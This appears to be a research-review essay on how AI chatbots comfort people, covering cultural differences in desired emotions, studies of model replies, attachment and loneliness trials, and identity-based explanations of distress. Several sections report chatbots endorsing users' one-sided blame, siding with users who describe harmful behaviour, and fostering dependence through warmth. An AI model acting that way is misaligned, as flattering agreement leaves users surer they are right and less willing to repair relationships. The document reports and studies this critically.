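Misreading emotions can still harm a user. A chatbot that mistakes contentment for happiness might congratulate someone who only wanted to sit quietly, and one that misses embarrassment might press for details. A developer would fix these errors of understanding with better examples of how people react, since changing the chatbot's objective wouldn't help.

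### Bland replies and English meanings

*REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a model's country of origin predicts its emotional style so poorly. The researchers asked 19 models, in Russian, for their opinions of 500 people, places, events and other subjects from the post-Soviet countries. Two other models scored the replies from 0 to 1 for valence and arousal. The models' average arousal ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, and their average valence from 0.61 to 0.76. Two Russian models, YandexGPT (0.34) and GigaChat (0.51), differed widely in arousal, and models from the same family often differed too.

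A better predictor of a model's arousal score was how often it gave generic answers that would fit almost any subject. Models that did so more often scored lower (a correlation of −0.81). YandexGPT gave such answers 55% of the time. Evasion explains only part of the difference, because the most expressive group of models still scored 0.14 higher than the most evasive group when generic answers were excluded. The gap also narrowed when the researchers asked for a description instead of an opinion.

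A low arousal score can therefore mean that a reply is bland rather than calming. "Grief is a natural process, and everyone experiences it differently" would probably score low but is unlikely to calm a mourner. A developer who selected replies for low arousal, hoping to avoid the arousal assumption, could end up with a chatbot that gives bland replies.

Arousal is also harder to score than valence. The two scoring models' ratings correlated .89 for valence but only .46 for arousal, though they ranked the 19 models in nearly the same order.

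*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) studied how three small open models represent emotion words in English, French, Spanish and Mandarin. Valence was easier to recover from the models' internal activity than arousal. A model may therefore distinguish good feelings from bad ones more reliably than excitement from calm.

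Ries and colleagues also found that the models had learned some real differences between languages. In English, the words closest to "frustrated" included "annoyed" and "angry". In Spanish, words such as "discouraged" and "distressed" were closer, which matches earlier research on how speakers use the word. These models had not yet been trained as assistants, so models can learn such differences before that training. An assistant that gives the same answer in every language may therefore have learned the differences but not use them, as the persona account suggests.

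Some of what the models had learned was centered on English. The models' internal activity for French and Spanish words matched the valence of the English translations better than the valence recorded for the original words. Mandarin did not show this pattern. The French result is weaker evidence than the Spanish one because native speakers had not rated all the French words.

### Newer models and replies to people in distress

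GPT-4o dates from 2024, and researchers have since tested newer models on related questions. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how 17 models, including Claude Opus 5, rated the arousal of about 900 images. The models first rated them with no age specified, and then as a young, middle-aged or older person. The default ratings were closest to the young person's for seven models, the middle-aged person's for ten, and the older person's for none.

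Older people tend to want excitement less than younger people do, so a default based on a younger person might suit them badly. But the models were rating how activating a picture was, which is different from deciding how a user should feel. The "older person" ratings also came from each model playing that role, and real older people might have rated the pictures differently.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 comforts people somewhat differently depending on the language they use. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave it the same 12 prompts in English and five other European languages. Its wording varied most between languages when it replied to emotional and creative prompts, and the way it referred people to institutions when offering emotional support also varied. But it tended to use culturally neutral templates instead of culture-specific content. Germans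 are less keen than Americans to avoid unpleasant feelings, so a template that suits the average American might move the average German away from sadness too soon. The study had only three replies per prompt in each language, assessed by a single expert, and differences in wording and referrals don't show whether the model steered people toward excitement or calm.

The tone of a reply is also weak evidence of which emotions it encourages. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) scored the emotions in eight models' answers to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. Optimism was the strongest pleasant emotion, averaging 0.65, but fear averaged 0.62. Fear may score highly just because an answer about anxiety has to mention what people are afraid of. Similarly, an optimistic answer might tell someone, often correctly, that treatment usually works, without suggesting that they should feel excited.

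Some benchmarks for emotional support assume that discomfort should be relieved. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) scores a model higher the faster and more steadily a user moves toward positive emotion. Most models kept users' average emotional level higher in English than in Chinese, which counts as better support in the paper. A chatbot that kept a mourner company in her sadness would score badly in either language, even if that was what she wanted.

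### What would show a bias in support conversations

To show a bias, researchers need to know how people wanted to feel as well as how they ended up feeling. A chatbot's own estimates of its users' feelings aren't enough. *PAIR* (2026) describes a support chatbot whose estimates matched users' ratings of valence fairly well (a correlation of .68) but matched their ratings of arousal less closely. Researchers would need to ask users to rate both valence and arousal before and after the conversation. Even those ratings could mislead, because people who start at an extreme tend to be nearer the middle the next time they are asked, whether or not anything has helped them. A comparison group who did something else for the same length of time would show how much of the change was due to the chatbot.

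A fuller test would also ask people, before they start, how they want to feel by the end. Researchers could then calculate two errors for each person:

- arousal error = arousal afterwards − arousal wanted
- valence error = valence afterwards − valence wanted.

The three invented mourners from the funeral example, Maya, Jonas and Lena, wanted arousal of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.3. A chatbot that cheers everyone up leaves them all at 0.5, so the errors are 0, 1.0 and 0.8, an average of 0.6. A chatbot that soothes everyone leaves them at −0.4, so the errors are −0.9, 0.1 and −0.1, an average of −0.3. Across many users, an average error well above zero, and above that of the comparison group, would be evidence of the arousal assumption. An average well below zero would show a bias toward calm.

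A chatbot that left half its users too excited and the other half too calm could still have an average near zero and appear unbiased. Researchers would therefore need to check whether people who wanted more arousal ended up with more. If everyone ended up at about the same level, the chatbot would be treating them all alike.

To test for the discomfort assumption, researchers should look at users who, like Lena, wanted to stay with their sadness. Lena wanted a valence of −0.2, and cheering her up leaves her at 0.4, an error of 0.6. If such users regularly ended up more cheerful than they had wanted, the chatbot would probably be making that assumption. Some might be glad they were cheered up, so researchers should also ask them about this afterwards and again the next day.

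The transcripts would show how the bias arises. Coders who speak the user's language could record whether the chatbot's first suggestion is lively or quiet, how many replies pass before it turns the conversation away from the loss, and whether it does so even after the person has said they want to talk about it. Researchers should write each opening message in several wordings and languages and run each version many times, since a single phrasing may produce an unusual answer. To find out whether training on human feedback causes a bias, a developer could run the same conversations with versions of one model saved before and after that training.

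## What comfort from AI does to the people who receive it

A chatbot could leave people feeling exactly as they wanted to and still do them little good, because what they do after the conversation matters too. In a typical support conversation, someone discloses a problem, and the chatbot validates the feeling by treating it as understandable, then offers advice or another way of seeing the problem. Ratings that people give during or just after the chat can't measure what they do next.

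### Disclosure

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* that Reddit users who confide in AI like that it is always available, doesn't judge them and spares them the worry of burdening anyone.

Experiments also link fear of judgment to choosing AI for support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people across three studies to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or with another participant. In each study, between 63% and 76% chose the AI. On average, people expected the human to be more supportive (d = 0.43) but more judgmental (d = 0.71). Those who chose the human expected no more judgment from a person than from an AI. The human was a stranger, so the results don't show that most people would rather confide in AI than in a friend.

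### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Once someone has disclosed a problem, a reply can be kind in tone and still be unhelpful. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this using research on interpersonal emotion regulation, which is how people change one another's feelings. That research separates comforting someone from changing how they interpret events. It also describes co-rumination, in which people support each other by going over a problem repeatedly, which can keep the distress going. Chi and colleagues distinguish three things a reply can do:

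- Soothe, by treating the feeling as understandable, calming the person or affirming their worth.
- Reframe, by offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction or gently questioning the person's moral judgment.
- Endorse, by agreeing with the person about what caused the problem or who is to blame, or by intensifying the emotion.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister ignored her throughout their father's funeral because her sister is selfish. The reply "That must have hurt" soothes her. "She may have been struggling to cope herself" reframes what happened. "Yes, that was selfish" endorses her view, although the chatbot has heard only one side.

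The researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies. The table shows how each role changed the scores, in standard deviations.

| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
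| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Chi and colleagues then showed some of the replies to 94 American adults, who rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). They noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. A company that trained its model on ratings like these would have little reason to prefer the therapist's replies, and might not notice if endorsement increased.

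Thirty is a small number, and the trained raters often disagreed with each other about endorsement. The readers were judging replies to someone else's troubles, and the study did not follow anyone to see how the replies affected them. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since a person who has really been mistreated may need to hear someone acknowledge it.

### Advice and what people do with it

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited experienced advisers, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, to compare AI replies with highly rated Reddit replies to posts about self-discipline. Without knowing the source, the advisers ranked the AI replies higher, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit, which they predicted rather than measured.

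In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with health, work or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had.

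Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but this difference was gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

A developer who rewarded mood at the end of the chat would teach the model to steer people away from their problems and toward their hobbies, but one who waited three weeks to measure the effects would see no reason to favor either topic. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

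### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Research on addiction distinguishes liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and showed personal interest in the user, and the colder ones were formal and distant.

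In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two rows are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chat was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chat was, twentieth session | +4 points |
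| Pleasantness of mood after a chat, averaged over the month | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04, no clear difference |

A company that compared the models on first impressions would choose a warm one. If it looked only at health after a month, it would have no reason to prefer either. Neither measure would reveal people's growing attachment to the AI. The researchers detected it by asking about it each week and by letting people say goodbye to the AI at the end, which 44% did even though it took extra time.

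About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people exposed to a warm AI, one more develops this pattern because of the warmth. Participants enjoyed a moderately warm version most and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some people off.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse in the group that had discussed personal matters. The difference is tiny, but most people would have expected that group to do better.

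### Loneliness and time with other people

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they chose. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialized less with other people.

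People who used ChatGPT the most ended up lonelier, socialized less and showed more signs of emotional dependence. But the researchers did not set how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Every group used ChatGPT, so the overall changes might have happened without it. For the same amount of use, people assigned personal topics were lonelier than those with no set topic, but less dependent.

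The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

Both links were weak. A person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would be expected to score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by this route. The researchers controlled for earlier wellbeing, but they measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey. Someone might have turned to the chatbot because their friends had moved away.

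The best evidence of benefit comes from an app designed to encourage contact with other people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 486 American students, giving some an app called Flourish for six weeks and putting the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how people feel and then suggests short activities, such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app, and their sense of belonging grew. By week six, they also reported more pleasant feelings (d = 0.33).

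Students with the app became calmer, but their vigor and unpleasant feelings did not change. A score made up only of energetic feelings would probably not have shown this benefit. However, the comparison students were on a waiting list, and their disappointment at missing out may have contributed to the difference. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app, and a third held shares in it.

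### Choosing an AI listener again

If comfort from AI replaces human company, the effect should show partly in whom people want to talk to next. In two of their studies, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human stranger, regardless of which they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

People rated the AI clearly above the human only if they had chosen the AI. Another AI model judged the AI's replies equally empathic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference probably came from how people received them. Earlier studies that found AI more empathic than humans may not apply to someone who wanted a person and got a chatbot.

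Among people assigned to talk with an AI, the share who said they would choose an AI over a stranger was 68% before the conversation and 70% after. Among those assigned to talk with a human, it fell from 62% to 46%. The researchers conclude that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again, but their counts suggest that the human conversations had the larger effect.

People who talked with a stranger found them much less judgmental than they had expected (d = 1.02). People who turn to a chatbot for fear of being judged may therefore be exaggerating the risk, and those who always confide in AI have less chance to find that out. But people who had chosen to talk with a human got less emotional support than they expected.

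Over a month, AI use seemed to shift whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the share of participants who would discuss such issues with an AI rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82% to 77%. Participants could choose both. The share choosing a human fell by ten percentage points among those assigned personal topics but barely changed among those assigned practical ones. These are survey answers, and nobody checked whom participants later talked to.

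### Seeking support in different cultures

Confiding in someone is a more common way of getting support in some cultures than in others. In *Culture and Social Support* (2008), the psychologists Heejung Kim, David Sherman and Shelley Taylor reviewed evidence that Asians and Asian Americans are less likely than European Americans to ask others for help with stress. Both groups worry more about burdening people, losing face or disturbing group harmony. They benefit more from implicit support, which is the comfort of being with people they are close to, or thinking about them, without discussing the problem.

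In one experiment, people facing a stressful task either wrote a letter asking someone close to them for help or wrote about a group they belonged to. Asian Americans showed less stress after writing about the group, while European Americans showed less stress after writing the letter.

This research suggests that a chatbot might suit people who hesitate to ask friends for help, because they can't burden it or lose face with it. But it also suggests that a chatbot might not suit them, because a support chatbot usually asks people to describe their problem, which may be the part of seeking help that some of them find stressful, and it can't offer the comfort of belonging to a family.

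Surveys can't show which prediction is right. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries. Among those who had used AI for emotional support, people in the United Kingdom and the United States trusted it more, saw more benefit in it and were keener to use it than people in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands. This gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, social status, religion and other characteristics. But country explained only 4% to 6% of the variation in attitudes, so nationality only weakly predicts what a person thinks of AI support.

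Usage did not split the same way. The share of people who had used AI for emotional support was 59% in the United Kingdom, 49% in Spain, 31% in the United States and about 20% in France. These figures are uncertain, because Kirk and colleagues found that only 33% of a sample matched to the British census had done so in the past year.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest simple explanations for the gap in attitudes, such as concerns about privacy or chatbots working better in English. Germans' greater acceptance of unpleasant feelings might also play a part, but the researchers did not ask about it.

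*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China about the kinds of support they got from AI and sorted them into five groups. The largest group, about a third of the sample, got the most emotional support and companionship from AI. This group also reported the lowest wellbeing (1.73, compared with 3.60 among those who got little support of any kind from AI) and the least support from other people.

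The same group also reported the least need for support, which is hard to reconcile with the obvious explanation that lonely, unhappy people turn to AI for company. The average wellbeing score of 1.73 is also extremely low if the questionnaire used its usual scale from 1 to 5. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive and did not test it statistically, because the number of groups was not stable.

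No known trial has tested whether replies that begin with comfort work differently across cultures. Luettgau et al. and Kirk et al. studied only people in Britain. Cachia et al. found no reliable differences between demographic groups, but all their participants were students at American colleges, and the app gave all its users the same kind of support.

### The case for and against easy comfort

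Critics of easy comfort worry that it makes people less able to bear distress. In *The Arrow*, the Buddha similarly says that a person who escapes pain through pleasure strengthens the habit of escaping. A chatbot makes escape possible at any hour. The worry is reasonable, but none of these trials directly measured people's tolerance for distress before and after relying on AI. The nearest evidence suggests the opposite, since students who used Flourish came to rate themselves as more resilient. But the app also gave them exercises, and a chatbot that only soothes might have a different effect.

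There is more evidence that comfort can get in the way of making up with other people. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng, in which chatbots tended to side with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behavior. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real conflict with an overly agreeable model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the agreeable replies more highly. A friend who has heard a woman complain about her sister four times may get impatient and tell her to phone the sister, which is unpleasant to hear but might end the quarrel.

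Temporary relief is still worth having, just as a painkiller is useful even if the patient is no healthier a month later. The trials that found no lasting benefit mostly recruited ordinary adults, many of whom had little distress to relieve, so they provide little evidence about people in despair.

Many people also lack better help. Cachia and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 76% of American students said they needed help with emotional or mental health problems, but only 38% had received professional support in the past year. In the seven-country survey, users rated constant availability and low cost as the greatest benefits of AI support.

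The people who stand to gain most from this relief may also be most at risk. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who were lonelier at the start tended to have more emotional conversations with ChatGPT and to be worse off at the end. Taking the chatbot away would remove a source of comfort without providing human company in its place.

Whether the comfort does harm depends largely on what the person would otherwise have done. If the mourner's sister is awake and would welcome a call, both may lose something when the mourner spends an hour with a chatbot instead. A widower with no family or close friends loses much less by talking to one tonight, though he could lose more over a year if it keeps him from meeting his neighbors. Researchers can study cases like his by comparing AI support with a waiting list, as in the Flourish trial. For cases like the mourner's, they would need to compare it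 with support from someone close, over weeks rather than five minutes.

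## Fitting support to the person without guessing from culture

The mourner's sister probably knows whether to put on a comedy or sit quietly with her. A chatbot the mourner is using for the first time has no such knowledge to draw on, and its developer might have it guess from her language or background. People seem to respond better to support that fits how they want to feel, but culture is a poor guide to how a particular person wants to feel.

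### Doctors whose manner fits the patient

Most of the evidence on matching comes from health care. Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2014), in *Choosing a Physician Depends on How You Want to Feel*, asked 185 American students to imagine they needed a new doctor. The students read about three doctors with similar training. One promoted vitality and a dynamic lifestyle, one promoted peace of mind and a relaxed lifestyle, and the third offered only medical care and information. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to choose each doctor.

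Students rated the lively doctor 0.37 higher for each extra point of ideal excitement on the five-point questionnaire, and the calm doctor 0.33 higher for each extra point of ideal calm. The result for the calm doctor fell just short of significance when the researchers included a few extreme answers. How excited or calm the students actually felt made no difference to their ratings. Trust seemed to explain the pattern, since students found the doctor who matched their ideal more trustworthy.

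Students liked the plain doctor (5.37) about as much as the lively one (5.28) and more than the calm one (4.76), and their ideals didn't predict who liked the plain doctor. A plain manner may therefore be a reasonable starting point for a helper who doesn't know what someone wants, although it could seem cold to a person in tears.

*Patients Respond More Positively to Physicians Who Focus on Their Ideal Affect* (Sims and Tsai, 2015) tested whether people also follow a doctor's advice more when the doctor's manner matches their ideal affect. The participants were 101 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area who believed they were trying out an online health center. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch videos of an actor playing either an enthusiastic or a soothing doctor. Both doctors gave the same six recommendations, such as taking a brisk walk after dinner and resting in the afternoon.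 The enthusiastic doctor said these would make people feel energized, while the soothing doctor said they would make people feel rested.

Each morning for five days, participants reported what they had done the day before and how they had wanted to feel. They could score up to 12 points a day for following the advice. The table shows how the results changed with each extra point of wanting excitement or calm.

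| Outcome | Enthusiastic doctor | Soothing doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed, per point of wanting excitement that day | +0.53 | −0.54 |
| Advice followed, per point of wanting calm that day | −0.16, no clear effect | +0.63 |
| Rating of doctor (1 to 7), per point of wanting excitement in a typical week | +0.77 | −0.25, no clear effect |
| Rating of doctor (1 to 7), per point of wanting calm in a typical week | −0.48 | +0.56 |

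The effects on following advice are modest relative to the average of about 6.6 points a day. How people wanted to feel in a typical week predicted how much they liked the doctor, but not how much of the advice they followed overall. Only how they wanted to feel on a particular day predicted how much of the advice they followed that day. This link is uncertain because people reported both the next morning, and someone who had skipped a recommended walk might have remembered wanting a quiet day.

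There is less evidence for matching support to the unpleasant feelings people want to avoid. Stanford Health Policy, a research center, reports a study of 92 people in which these feelings, called avoided affect, did not predict who chose health care options that promised to prevent unpleasant states.

Cultural groups also differ in how much they prefer lively doctors to calm ones. In *Asian Americans Respond Less Favorably to Excitement (vs. Calm)-Focused Physicians*, Sims, Koopmann-Holm and colleagues (2017) asked 198 adults to rate one of each. No group preferred the calm doctor, but European Americans rated the lively doctor 1.07 points higher, Chinese Americans 0.38 and Hong Kong Chinese only 0.06. In a second study, of 81 community college students, Asian Americans remembered less of a lively doctor's advice than European Americans did.

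The researchers attribute the differences in preference to a chain in which culture affects how much people want to influence others, which affects the emotions they want to feel, which affects their choice of doctor. But their figures imply that this chain accounts for only about 4% of the difference between groups. Most of the difference must have other causes, so a group's preference for a lively doctor is weak evidence that its members want to feel excited.

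### What people in different cultures want from AI

For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about their ideal AI. Each person read about one of six future systems, such as an AI that manages people's wellbeing or one that detects errors in a factory. Participants rated how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected with it, then chose between pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with or without feelings.

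| Preference | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred an AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Preferred an AI that needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

Ge and colleagues attribute the results to how people see themselves. In their account, European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the environment and acting on it, while Chinese people tend to see the two as connected, with the environment also acting on the person. African Americans draw on both views. The Chinese participants rated control lower and connection higher, so a general habit of giving high or low ratings can't explain the pattern.

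But the Chinese participants still considered control about as important as connection. They were also younger than the Americans, ranked higher on the income scale and included more men, though the differences in the groups' answers remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Only about 20 people in each group would have read about the wellbeing system, and Ge and colleagues caution that stated preferences may not predict how people use AI. The survey also didn't ask whether people wanted AI to make them feel excited or calm.

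A 2025 study by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* asked 675 students at a Canadian university how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend or a chatbot. Students of East Asian and European descent both expected to enjoy the conversation with a friend more, but the gap was much smaller among East Asian students (d = 1.60, compared with 2.85). East Asian students born in Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot less than those born elsewhere, so people who share an ancestry can differ too.

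A second study, of 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States, found similar cultural differences, which the researchers linked to how readily people attribute human qualities to technology. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports that familiarity with such technology didn't fully explain the differences, and that participants responded to imagined situations, not real chatbots.

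Being open to a chatbot's company is different from wanting a particular feeling from it. A developer could learn from these studies that a companion app might find more people willing to use it in Shanghai than in Chicago, but not whether the app should tell those users jokes.

### How little a group reveals about a person

Group averages can differ reliably and still be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose two groups are the same size and the scores in each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The higher group's average is d standard deviations above the lower group's, which is set at 0. The best way to guess a person's group from their score alone is to guess the higher group if the score is above the midpoint, d/2, and the lower group otherwise.

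This guess is right for members of the lower group who score below d/2. Their share is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x units above its average. The two curves are mirror images around the midpoint, so the guess is right equally often for the higher group:

chance of guessing correctly = Φ(d/2).

In the pooled survey data, European Americans and East Asians differ by d = 0.32 in wanting excitement and by d = 0.51 in wanting dull or sleepy feelings. Guessing from culture which side of the midpoint between the two group averages a person falls on would be right about 56% of the time for excitement (Φ(0.16)) and about 60% for dull or sleepy feelings (Φ(0.255)), compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even the difference between European Americans and Chinese people in wanting connection with AI, roughly d = 1.15, would raise accuracy only to about 72%.

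Guessing what a person wants to feel from their culture is also unreliable. The difference between European Americans and East Asians in wanting excitement is d = 0.32, which puts about 56% of European Americans and 44% of East Asians above the midpoint between the two group averages. An app that assumed every European American was above the midpoint and every East Asian below it would be wrong about 44% of its users. Group membership accounts for d²/(d² + 4) of the variation between people, which is 2.5% for excitement and 6% for dullness.

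People's own answers are much more informative than their group membership. In the study of enthusiastic and soothing doctors, the excitement people said they wanted in a typical week correlated .53 with the excitement they wanted, on average, over the five days of the study. Their typical-week answers account for about 28% of the variation in that average, roughly eleven times as much as group membership does. Some of this advantage may arise because people use the rating scale the same way each time.

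Suppose half of a chatbot's users are like Maya and half are like Jonas, the invented mourners from the funeral example. Maya wants to feel lively, and Jonas wants to feel peaceful. The chatbot can cheer people up or soothe them, and the aim is to leave them as close as possible to how they want to feel.

- If it treats everyone alike, the best it can do is an average distance of 0.55.
- If it guesses from culture and is right 56% of the time, the distance is 0.51.
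- If it asks and the answers are right 80% of the time, the distance is 0.32.
- If it always knows, the distance is 0.16.

Guessing from culture therefore achieves about a tenth of the possible improvement, while asking achieves almost 60%. The figure for asking assumes that it is 80% accurate, but asking would be better than guessing at any accuracy above 56%.

Small average differences are more useful for planning. At d = 0.32, European Americans would be about twice as likely as East Asians to score more than two standard deviations above the East Asian average for wanting excitement (roughly 5% versus 2%). A company could reasonably consider this when deciding how many lively activities to include in each country's version of an app, as long as users could choose which activities to do.

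### When a chatbot explains distress by identity

A user may mention their background without being asked. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to that information, using 1,307 social media posts by people in distress, most of whom expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. None of the posts mentioned the writer's ethnicity, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status. The researchers added one sentence at the start, such as "I'm an immigrant", and left the rest unchanged.

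Each post had 16 versions. One was the post alone, and the other 15 each added a sentence about the writer. Nine of these sentences named a marginalized identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant) and four a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). The other two described the writer as a student or a teacher, to check whether any personal detail would have the same effect. Six models replied to every version, so any consistent difference between replies to the same post came from the added sentence.

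The models were about equally likely to engage with the person, recognize a risk of suicide and suggest crisis services whichever identity the post mentioned. But they differed in how they explained the distress. Another AI model judged whether each reply presumed that the writer's identity was a cause. One of the researchers checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 49.

| Replies blaming distress on identity | Marginalized | Majority |
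|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, suicidal posts | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, self-harm posts | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, suicidal posts | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, self-harm posts | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| All six models, posts about loneliness without suicidal content | 5.8% | 0.3% |

Most replies did not make this mistake, and one of the models almost never did. The rates were highest for immigrants, reaching 34% for Gemini on the self-harm posts. In one example, a model's reply to a person worried about rent mentioned "financial worries" when the writer was White but "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant. In another, someone felt alone after their only close friend had died. When the writer was Black, the model said the experience was especially common among Black people, whom others often expect to be strong.

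Such replies sound sympathetic, so a reader could easily miss the error. Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering", a term from earlier research on how medical students described refugee patients. They accept that discrimination causes distress, and an explanation the post doesn't support could still be true. Someone may also open with "I'm an immigrant" because it's relevant. But models rarely treated "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher" as a cause, so the sentence's position can't fully explain the error.

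Instructions written with a clinician reduced the rate to below 1% on both the suicidal and the self-harm posts. The instructions were about assessing suicide risk and didn't mention identity. For people in crisis, they required a short reply that directed the person to help and gave no general advice, which left little room for explanations of any kind. The models also referred to identity less overall, so they may not have learned to tell when it was relevant.

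The audit covered only single replies to English posts and did not test whether the models steered people toward excitement or calm. But a chatbot that attributes a tenant's worry to immigration could make a similar mistake with a Japanese mourner by assuming she wants calm because she is Japanese.

### Four ways to learn what someone wants

A chatbot can infer how a person wants to feel from the language they write in, the identity they mention or their past behavior, or it can ask. No known study compares all four methods on the same people, but each leads to foreseeable errors and loss of privacy.

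| Source | Likely errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | Misjudges bilingual people and migrants, and groups together everyone who writes in English | Low, though users may not realize what the chatbot infers |
| Stated identity | Ignores the overlap between groups and invites stereotypes | High if the company stores it, because ethnicity or religion can expose people to discrimination |
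| Past behavior | Reflects habits and what the chatbot offered before, and misses an unusual evening | Highest, because it needs a long record of private conversations |
| Asking | People may not know, or may say what they think is proper | Low if the chatbot uses the answer only in that conversation |

Language can be a misleading guide to a person's culture. In the study of 198 adults, 22 of the 65 Chinese Americans answered in Chinese and the other 43 in English. A chatbot that inferred culture from language would treat those 43 like European Americans. Models also don't reliably adopt the expected cultural style when the language changes.

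Past behavior is a useful guide to what people want because they don't have to understand or describe their own wishes. But a chatbot that always opens with a joke will learn that its user responds to jokes, not whether she would have preferred quiet. It could find out by sometimes offering something else.

Asking is usually the best of the four, but people can't always answer. Sims and colleagues (2014) suggested that people may not notice how their ideal affect influences their choices, and that an option that fits it may simply feel right. Such a person might struggle to say how they want to feel but find it easy to choose between two kinds of help. Others know what they want but are embarrassed by it, such as a mourner who wants to laugh but thinks she ought to be sad. People who worry about burdening others can find it a strain to be asked about their feelings.

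Because wishes also change from day to day, a chatbot should ask about now and treat last month's answer as out of date.

### An exchange that asks well

Suppose the mourner writes that she is home from her father's funeral and feels low. The chatbot says it is sorry, then asks whether she would like to talk about him, take her mind off the day, or just have some company. She says she doesn't know. The chatbot says that's fine and asks how the evening has been. She mentions finding his reading glasses in a coat pocket, and the chatbot asks what he liked to read.

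Twenty minutes later she writes that she is tired of crying. The chatbot asks whether she would like to stop there or talk about something lighter. She asks for something funny, and it tells her a joke. It also mentions that her sister might appreciate a call.

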